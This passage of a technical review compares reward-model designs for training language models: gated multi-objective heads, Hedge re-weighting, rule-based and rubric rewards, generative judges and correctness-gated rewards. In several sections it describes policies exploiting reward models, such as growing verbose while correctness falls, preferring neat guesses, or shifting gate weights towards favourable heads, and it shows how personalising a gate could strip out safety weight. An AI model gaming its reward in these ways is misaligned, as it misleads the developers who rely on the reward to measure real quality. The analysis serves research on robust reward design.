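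They offer two theoretical reasons why this should help. One is a lower bound on the average of the rating heads' scores, r_m, in terms of the preference score, r_s:

r_m ≥ c · r_s − ε

The constant c is larger when the ratings rise more strongly with overall preference. The bound means that a response with a high preference score can't have an arbitrarily low average rating. But Zhang, Liu and colleagues don't estimate ε, and the guarantee is weak if ε is large. With c = 0.5 and ε = 2, a preference score of 3 guarantees only that the average rating is above −0.5. Because the bound applies to predicted ratings, it also can't rule out responses that all the heads rate too highly.

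The other argument for joint training is that ratings and preferences both carry information about the backbone's best parameters. Training on both should therefore reduce random error in the parameter estimates and in both kinds of score. This holds for large samples if the model is correct and both tasks share the same ideal parameters, but real tasks can conflict. In one comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model, joint training raised the rating heads' RewardBench average from 76.3 to 80.7 but lowered their Chat Hard score from 65.1 to 61.0.

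The average gains were often large. These RewardBench scores come from models trained on 40,000 preference pairs, HelpSteer2's ratings, or both:

| Score used | Backbone | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference head | Gemma 2B | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Preference head | Mistral 7B | 68.5 | 77.8 |
| Average of rating heads | Gemma 2B | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Average of rating heads | Mistral 7B | 66.0 | 79.9 |

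The joint models also learned from more data, because they used both datasets. To separate the effect of joint training from that of extra data, Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment. They turned HelpSteer2's ratings into preference pairs and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on both forms of the same data. The rating heads' average rose from 51.3 to 56.8, and from 50.0 to 56.3 when they did the same with UltraFeedback. Joint training therefore seems to add about 6 points even without new data, although these models were barely better than chance.

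They used a gate only in their comparison with larger reward models. Their gated 8-billion-parameter model scored 90.4 on RewardBench, the same as they report for ArmoRM, after training on about a sixteenth as much data. It scored higher than ArmoRM on Chat Hard (85.1 against 76.8) and lower on Reasoning (91.3 against 97.3). The newer backbone and preference data may explain much of this result, and the comparison doesn't include an ungated version of the same model.

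### Over-optimisation with and without named heads

In their over-optimisation experiments, Zhang, Liu and colleagues used the preference head alone or averaged it with the rating heads. These experiments test whether training on ratings helps, but not whether a gate does.

One test used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with no penalty for drifting away from the starting model. When the prompts came from the same collection as the reward model's data, the gold score for an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model rose slowly and then fell, while the reward model's own score kept rising. With SMORM, the gold score rose throughout. The best-of-n results were similar.

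Zhang, Liu and colleagues then trained the reward models on a different preference collection to test them on unfamiliar prompts. ODIN, a reward model with separate heads for quality and length, did slightly better than at the start in best-of-n but got worse under PPO, so controlling for length alone was not enough. Averaging a preference model with a separately trained rating model helped under PPO, but in best-of-n it did worse than the preference model alone. They attribute this to the weak rating heads. A gated model has the same problem if the gate gives weight to poor heads.

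SMORM's gold score rose in both tests. In a repeat of the experiment with reward models based on Mistral 7B, the ordinary model no longer showed clear over-optimisation, but SMORM still had the higher gold score.

The gold model is itself a reward model, so GPT-4o also compared answers to 500 prompts. It chose the SMORM-trained model's answer in 75.7% of cases and the answer from the model trained with an ordinary reward model in 23.8%.

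They also used SMORM's rating heads to examine what had changed. Training against the ordinary reward model raised only the complexity and verbosity scores, while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell, which is a useful pattern to watch for when training on any multi-objective model. Training against SMORM's preference head raised all five scores, but this result is partly circular because the rating heads share a backbone with the head that supplied the reward.

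### Training a model with a gated score

Wang, Mu and colleagues come closest to testing a gate in reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against the same frozen heads, one with the original sparse gate and the other with a gate adjusted to favour creativity. They did the same for scientific rigour. Because only the gate differs, any systematic difference between the trained models comes from the gate's weights.

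Another language model compared the answers to 200 test prompts. It judged the adjusted version more creative in 53.0% of cases and the original in 45.5%. For rigour, the figures were 52.0% and 44.5%. The adjusted versions also did better on overall quality. But the differences in creativity and rigour are each 15 answers, about one standard error, and the study describes only one comparison for each quality. The experiment suggests, but doesn't establish, that changing a gate can steer a trained model without obvious harm. It doesn't test whether a gate resists over-optimisation better than fixed weights do.

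Neither this experiment nor the SMORM runs trained a model on ArmoRM's own score, so they can't show whether ArmoRM's correction keeps answers from growing during training. A developer who trains on that score should save the model at regular intervals and compare average answer length, each head's contribution and people's preferences across the saved versions. If the score and the length rise together while people stop preferring the newer answers, the developer should go back to an earlier version.

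## Adjusting the gate or replacing it

Wang, Mu and colleagues adjusted the gate to favour creativity using about 50 labelled comparisons, while keeping the heads frozen. This kind of adjustment needs little data, but the quality of the heads limits how well it works. A developer can also replace the gate with written rules, with a selector that takes the response as input, or with criteria written for each prompt. Some training methods don't use a weighted sum.

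### Re-weighting frozen heads

Suppose a developer wants a reward model to favour humour and has a few dozen pairs in which people marked the funnier response. Each head already gives a probability that the marked response is better, written pₖ for head k. Shen and colleagues update MiCRo's gate with an algorithm called Hedge, which moves weight towards the heads that predicted the label well:

new weight of head k = gₖ pₖ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ gⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

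The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights react to a single label. Here is one update with invented numbers:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current weight | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability for the marked response | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| New weight, τ = 1 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| New weight, τ = 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| New weight, τ = 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

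At τ = 1 the update is Bayes' rule, and the new weight is the probability that the label came from hidden group k. Shen and colleagues set τ to 0.001 or 0.0001, which makes each update almost winner-take-all. At τ = 0.001, if two heads start with equal weights and assign the label probabilities of 0.800 and 0.795, the first ends up with 99.8% of their combined weight.

The new weights are only targets. The gate trains to output weights closer to them, and the process repeats. Across many similar prompts, the gate's weights settle near the average target. If head 3 wins on 35 of 50 examples, head 1 on 10 and head 2 on 5, the weights approach 0.7 for head 3, 0.2 for head 1 and 0.1 for head 2.

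The per-example version of Hedge favours heads with large score differences. Suppose one head ranks 60% of pairs correctly by wide margins, and another ranks 90% correctly by narrow ones. The first head has the lower loss on every example it ranks correctly, so it ends up with a weight of about 0.6 despite being much less accurate. The standard version adds up each head's losses over all the examples, so the first head's confident mistakes would count against it. A developer using the per-example version should first rescale the heads' score differences to a similar spread.

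### What 50 examples changed

Wang, Mu and colleagues tested this update on seven qualities from RPR, including humour, scientific rigour and factual accuracy. For each quality they used 50 pairs to adjust the gate and then measured how often the model chose the response that was better on that quality. They also tested HyRe, which adjusts the weights of an ensemble of 20 reward models.

| Model | Before | After | Gain |
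|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse gate | 46.3% | 72.1% | 25.8 |
| SARM | 48.8% | 64.1% | 15.3 |
| Ordinary gate | 43.9% | 53.5% | 9.6 |
| MiCRo | 43.9% | 53.3% | 9.4 |
| HyRe | 43.5% | 49.5% | 6.0 |
| ArmoRM | 42.2% | 42.9% | 0.6 |

Every model started below the 50% expected from guessing, because most of these qualities conflicted with its general preferences. The sparse model chose the funnier response in only 29.8% of the humour pairs before adjustment and in 80.6% afterwards. On factual accuracy, which it already favoured, its score rose only from 78.9% to 83.6%. Even five examples per quality raised its average by about 14 points, and the gains levelled off at around 100 examples.

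The sparse and ordinary gates have the same architecture and training data, so their difference in performance comes from the sparsity, balance and diversity penalties. When the heads disagree, the gate's choice among them matters. But the size of the sparse gate's advantage depends heavily on the data. When Wang, Mu and colleagues trained the heads on LMArena instead, the sparse gate reached 79.2% after adjustment, the ordinary gate 78.7% and HyRe 80.0%. With a Qwen backbone and the original data, the sparse gate led the ordinary one by 14 points.

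### Why ArmoRM hardly moved

Wang, Mu and colleagues don't explain ArmoRM's result. One possible explanation is that its 19 named heads don't cover these qualities. It has no head for humour, and it scored the funnier response higher in 14.3% of pairs both before and after adjustment. If the helpfulness, correctness and coherence heads all score the serious answer higher, no set of non-negative weights on those heads can reverse the ranking.

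That can't be the whole explanation. Five of the seven accuracies didn't change, including those for scientific rigour and factual accuracy, where ArmoRM does have relevant heads. Even highly correlated heads rank some pairs differently, so a large shift in weight should have changed some of the model's rankings. The update may not have moved ArmoRM's gate very far.

ArmoRM also did better on PersonalLLM, which uses simulated users. There, 50 examples raised ArmoRM's accuracy by 1.2 points and the sparse gate's by 2.5, while the ordinary gate's fell by 0.7. The RPR result is therefore weak evidence that named heads in general adapt badly. A developer could check whether the heads are the problem by fitting 19 non-negative weights directly to the 50 pairs, with a penalty for moving far from the original weights. If accuracy still doesn't rise, the heads are the problem; otherwise, it's the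 method of updating the gate.

It may be easier to state the preference in the prompt. ArmoRM averaged 84.0% on nine RPR qualities in Shen and colleagues' test, without any adjustment, because each prompt included the criterion. The two results aren't directly comparable, because RPR's criteria are specific to each prompt and some come close to describing the winning response. For a request about a web page layout, for example, the criterion asks for clear, easy-to-follow instructions for implementing the design. Still, a developer who can put a preference into words should try adding it to the prompt first, because this requires no labels or training.

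Another shortcut is to have a model infer a new person's preferences from example comparisons without retraining. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a simple one-layer transformer can fail at this even with unlimited examples. It averages the labelled comparisons and applies one fixed linear conversion, but the average isn't proportional to the strength of the preference. If every pair differs by one unit on a single quality, a person who values that unit at 1 produces an average of 0.46, and a person who values it at 4 produces 0.96. A conversion that is right for the first person gives 2.1 for the second instead of 4, so the model predicts the second person's choices with 89% confidence when the true figure is 98%.

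Sun and colleagues add people's response times, which carry information about preference strength, but in their model ordinary logistic regression would also recover the right values from enough yes-or-no labels. The proof is a reason to fit the weights properly, but it doesn't rule out personalising a gate with a few comparisons.

### How adjustment can weaken safety

Wang, Mu and colleagues warn that adapting a reward model to individuals could bypass safety constraints. The Hedge update could do this with a single label. Suppose the gate weights helpfulness at 0.3 and safety at 0.7, and a user marks a dangerous answer as better than a refusal. The helpfulness head assigns that preference a probability of 0.6, and the safety head assigns it 0.4. After the update, the target weight on safety falls from 0.70 to 0.61 at τ = 1, and to almost zero at τ = 0.001.

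Shen and colleagues recommend switching off latent heads that fail a safety audit, but an update can still move weight away from a good safety head. A developer can prevent that by keeping the safety weight outside the part adjusted using users' labels and running the same safety tests on every adjusted gate before using it.

### Written rules

Meta's 2023 rule for Llama 2, which switched from the helpfulness score to the safety score for tagged prompts and for safety scores below 0.15, required no training itself, and anyone could check why a response got its reward. Its behaviour near the threshold was less sensible, as these invented scores for an untagged prompt show:

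| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

B loses most of its reward over a difference of 0.02 in safety. D is as unhelpful as C and much less safe, but it gets a higher reward. This is because D falls below the threshold, so its reward is its safety score, which is slightly higher than its very low helpfulness score. A gate's weighted sum can't produce either error.

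OpenAI's rule-based rewards of 2024 applied written rules at a finer level, to individual features of a response. Suppose that when the model should refuse a request, an apology adds 0.5 to the reward and judgemental language subtracts 1.5. A preachy refusal that apologizes and scores 1.2 with the ordinary reward model then gets 1.2 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.2. A plain refusal that apologizes and scores 0.8 gets 1.3. If the refusals are still too preachy after training, the developer can increase that one penalty. With a learned gate, the developer would need new preference pairs, and these might not change the right weight.

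The drawback is that people have to decide in advance what each kind of prompt requires and which faults to look for, whereas a gate can learn a trade-off that nobody has written down.

### When a safety floor and a gate disagree

A rule can also guarantee a minimum score, which a gate can't. Suppose response A scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, while response B scores 0 and 0.7. The developer wants the most helpful response with a safety score of at least 0.5.

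| Method | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate with a safety weight of 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.49 | A |
| Helpfulness multiplied by safety | 0.30 | 0.00 | A |
| Llama 2's rule, untagged prompt | 1.00 | 0.00 | A |
| Llama 2's rule, tagged prompt | 0.30 | 0.70 | B |
| Safety floor of 0.5 | excluded | allowed | B |

With a safety weight of 0.7, the unsafe response A still wins, because the gate prefers B only when the weight is above 0.714. If the safety scores were 0.45 and 0.55, on either side of the floor, the weight would have to be above 0.909. In general, a completely helpful response beats a completely unhelpful one that is safer by d unless the safety weight is above 1 / (1 + d). As the gap shrinks, the required weight approaches 1, which a softmax never reaches. Multiplying the scores doesn't help here, because B's helpfulness is zero. A's safety score is above Llama 2's threshold of 0.15,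 so under that rule the outcome depends on the prompt's safety tag.

The floor makes the developer's intention explicit and is easy to audit, but it depends entirely on the safety head's accuracy near the threshold. If the head wrongly scores every useful answer about killing a frozen program at 0.4, the floor excludes all of them, whereas a gate could reduce the weight on safety for that prompt. Many developers will want both, with a floor for prompts that a classifier marks as dangerous and a gate to rank the answers that pass.

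### Selectors that take the response as input

ArmoRM's gate uses only the prompt, whereas the gate in *PrefMoE* uses a simulated robot's whole sequence of states and actions. The model averages the sequence's features over time, and a small network turns the average into weights for four experts. Two attempts at the same task can therefore get different weights.

On six walking and running tasks, robots trained with this reward averaged 84.3, compared with 77.4 for the same model with one expert. The single expert did about as well when the labels came from 10 annotators, but fell behind as their number rose to 100. On door opening, where the paper argues that annotators all looked for the same moment of contact, four experts did worse than one (74.7% success against 80.8%).

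*PrefMoE* attributes the gains to the variety of criteria that annotators use. That explanation is incomplete, because the gate's input doesn't include who labelled a pair, so the prediction is the same for two annotators who disagree about it. Some of the gains could also come from four experts having more parameters than one. A test with four equally weighted experts would show how much the gate itself adds.

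For language models, a gate of this kind gives up a useful property. When two responses to a prompt share the same weights, one that scores higher on every head always wins. If the weights depend on the response, it may lose:

| Response | Head 1 | Head 2 | Weights | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.68 |

B scores lower than A on both heads but still gets the higher reward. A language model in training could learn to exploit this by writing responses that shift the weight towards whichever head scores them highest. This also makes auditing harder, because part of the difference in reward between A and B comes from the change in weights, so a head's contribution is no longer its weight times its score difference.

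*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that only the prompt and both responses together show which qualities matter and how much. But a weighted sum already adapts to the pair in one important way. If two answers are equally accurate, their accuracy difference is zero, and the other heads determine which answer scores higher. The paper's example, that accuracy should far outweigh politeness on factual questions, depends only on the prompt, so a gate that sees only the prompt could handle it.

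The argument is stronger for qualities that no head measures. One of two recipes might call for an ingredient the user is allergic to. A model that examines both responses can detect this and treat it as decisive, while a gate can only re-weight the scores it has.

Choosing the criteria separately for each pair can also produce verdicts that don't form a ranking. Suppose A, B and C score (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3) on three qualities. If the first quality decides between A and B, the second between B and C, and the third between C and A, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Training needs one score per response, which Wang, Wang and colleagues get by running a double-elimination tournament. For 16 responses, a standard tournament of this kind takes 30 or 31 comparisons, whereas a gated model scores each response once.

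### Criteria written for each prompt

Rubric rewards replace both the heads and the gate with a list of criteria for each prompt. A judge model decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the available points:

reward = Σₖ wₖcₖ / Σₖ wₖ

where cₖ is 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 otherwise. The weights wₖ do the gate's job, but their author sets them openly.

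*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses HealthBench, which has expert-written criteria for 5,000 health conversations. In one conversation, a user asks whether a new herbal supplement could interact with blood pressure medication. The rubric gives 5 points for a sound and safe answer and 4 for asking for useful context, such as the name of the supplement. A sound and safe answer that doesn't ask for context gets 5/9, or 0.56. For a doctor's question about cardiac arrest, the rubric gives 10 points for stating the correct depth of chest compressions and 9 for the standard dose of adrenaline. A general correctness head would need to have learned these facts, while the rubric supplies them to the judge.

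This makes rubrics far easier to audit than a gate's weights, because the developer can see which criterion a response failed and edit it without training anything. Rubrics also take more compute. The median HealthBench prompt is 65 tokens long, but its criteria take up 624, and Lan and colleagues mostly used a 32-billion-parameter judge that had to check the criteria for every response. New prompts need new criteria, whereas a gate outputs weights for any prompt.

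A weak judge also leaves room for over-optimisation. When Lan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a judge of the same size, the trained model scored 0.85 with that judge but 0.63 with a 32-billion-parameter judge. Training with the larger judge instead raised the larger judge's score only to 0.69, so most of the small judge's extra points did not reflect real quality.

### Judges that write their own reasons

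Generative reward models choose the criteria themselves. They write a critique of two responses and then pick the better one. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained such models, called RM-NLHF, and compared them with ArmoRM and other reward models on seven benchmarks.

| Reward model | Parameters | Output | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF | 7 billion | critique and verdict | 63.4 |
| ArmoRM | 8 billion | gated score | 65.7 |
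| URM | 8 billion | gated score | 67.7 |
| Skywork-Reward | 8 billion | single score | 68.7 |
| RM-NLHF | 32 billion | critique and verdict | 73.0 |
| GPT-5 | not disclosed | critique and verdict | 74.6 |

At a similar size, ArmoRM was more accurate than the generative model. The 32-billion-parameter generative model beat ArmoRM by 7.3 points, but has four times as many parameters and must generate text for every comparison. Size probably accounts for much of the difference, since a 70-billion-parameter reward model that gives a single score averaged 71.8. ArmoRM did slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter model on HREF, a test of instruction following (73.2 against 71.7). It did worst on a benchmark of writing preferences, where it scored 45.0 and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 61.8.

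A written critique may not give the real reason for a verdict, even though it looks easier to audit than 19 weights. In one example, a model correctly preferred the first of two answers about the French Revolution. It wrote that both were factually correct and that the first was better structured, but the human critique pointed to factual errors in the second. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that the critiques were flawed for 26% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% from an open 7-billion-parameter judge. These figures may be too high, because a critique counted as flawed if it differed too much from the human one, even if its reasons were valid. A head's contribution, by contrast, is an exact part of the calculation that produced the verdict, although its name can be misleading.

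Developers control these judges through instructions, which are easy to change, but changing them affects the verdicts less predictably than changing a weight does.

### One objective at a time

Lan and colleagues train on objectives one at a time instead of combining them. They sort HealthBench's criteria into accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. In each pass through the data, the reward comes from only one of these classes. They compared this method with the ordinary rubric reward, using 4,000 prompts for training and 1,000 for evaluation, and averaged the scores over five runs.

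| Qwen3 model | Weighted sum | Alternating | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.556 | 0.576 | 220 → 90 |
| 4 billion | 0.690 | 0.716 | 260 → 120 |
| 8 billion | 0.750 | 0.761 | 290 → 140 |
| 14 billion | 0.762 | 0.788 | 340 → 180 |

The gains of 1 to 3 points are modest but consistent, and each training step takes about half as long because the judge reads fewer criteria. The order of the classes also matters. With the 4-billion-parameter model, fixed orders averaged 0.712. Lan and colleagues tried training briefly on every class before each pass, then continued with the class that helped most. Using 30% of the data for this search raised the score to 0.746. The search made training about 30% longer and increased total GPU time by about 150%, because five trial versions had to train in parallel.

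They attribute the gains to variance, arguing that a weighted average varies less than its parts and so weakens the training signal. They measured a variance of 0.10 for the combined reward and 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate classes. The same averaging effect reduces noise in a gated score. The difference in variance probably doesn't explain the gains, because their training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the average reward for each prompt and divides by the standard deviation. Rewards of 0.4 and 0.6 therefore have exactly the same effect as rewards of 0.2 and 0.8. More likely, focusing on one class changes which responses the training favours, so the model can't make up for poor accuracy with good communication.

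The comparison is between alternating training and weights written into the rubrics, so it doesn't show whether alternating would beat a learned gate. Alternating also gives the developer less control over trade-offs. A gate can make accuracy count twice as much as style on medical questions. With alternating training, the developer can only change how often each class comes up and in what order, and later passes may undo some of what the model learned earlier.

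### Paying for style only when the answer is correct

A correctness-gated reward gives the model credit for qualities such as format and brevity only if its answer is right. The gate is not learned. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends this approach when a model has learned to exploit a multi-objective reward. Typically, the reward keeps rising while accuracy falls, as happened for 1,302 steps in one of Verma's training runs.

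For example, suppose a full attempt at a hard maths problem is correct 20% of the time and gets a style score of 0.4, while a quick, neat guess is correct 5% of the time and gets a style score of 1. The first reward below weights correctness and style equally. The second gives 1 + 0.5 × style for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one.

| Strategy | Average weighted sum | Average conditional reward |
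|---|---|---|
| Full attempt | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Neat guess | 0.53 | 0.08 |

Under the weighted sum, the model learns to guess neatly. A gate could fix this by raising the weight on correctness to 0.95 for maths prompts, which gives the full attempt 0.21 and the guess 0.10. But if the problem is so hard that a full attempt succeeds 1% of the time and a guess never does, the guess again scores higher, 0.05 to 0.03. The conditional reward is still higher for the full attempt in that case.

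Wang, Wang and colleagues tested a reward of this kind when training their 7-billion-parameter judge. The judge got 1 for a correct verdict, plus a bonus if its critique resembled a human's, and nothing for a wrong verdict. Its benchmark average was 63.4, compared with 62.8 when a wrong verdict could also earn the bonus and 61.6 without any bonus. Making the bonus conditional added only 0.6 points, but it also kept training stable. With the unconditional bonus, the quality of the critiques stopped improving and sometimes declined.

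The rule takes little compute, is easy to audit and is hard to exploit through style, but it requires a reliable check of correctness, such as an answer key or a unit test. No such check exists for a poem or a letter of condolence, where a learned gate can still weigh one quality against another. The rule can also leave the model with nothing to learn from. If each attempt at a problem has a 5% chance of being correct, 44% of groups of 16 attempts contain no correct answer, and every attempt in those groups gets a reward of zero. At a 1% chance, this happens in 85% of groups.
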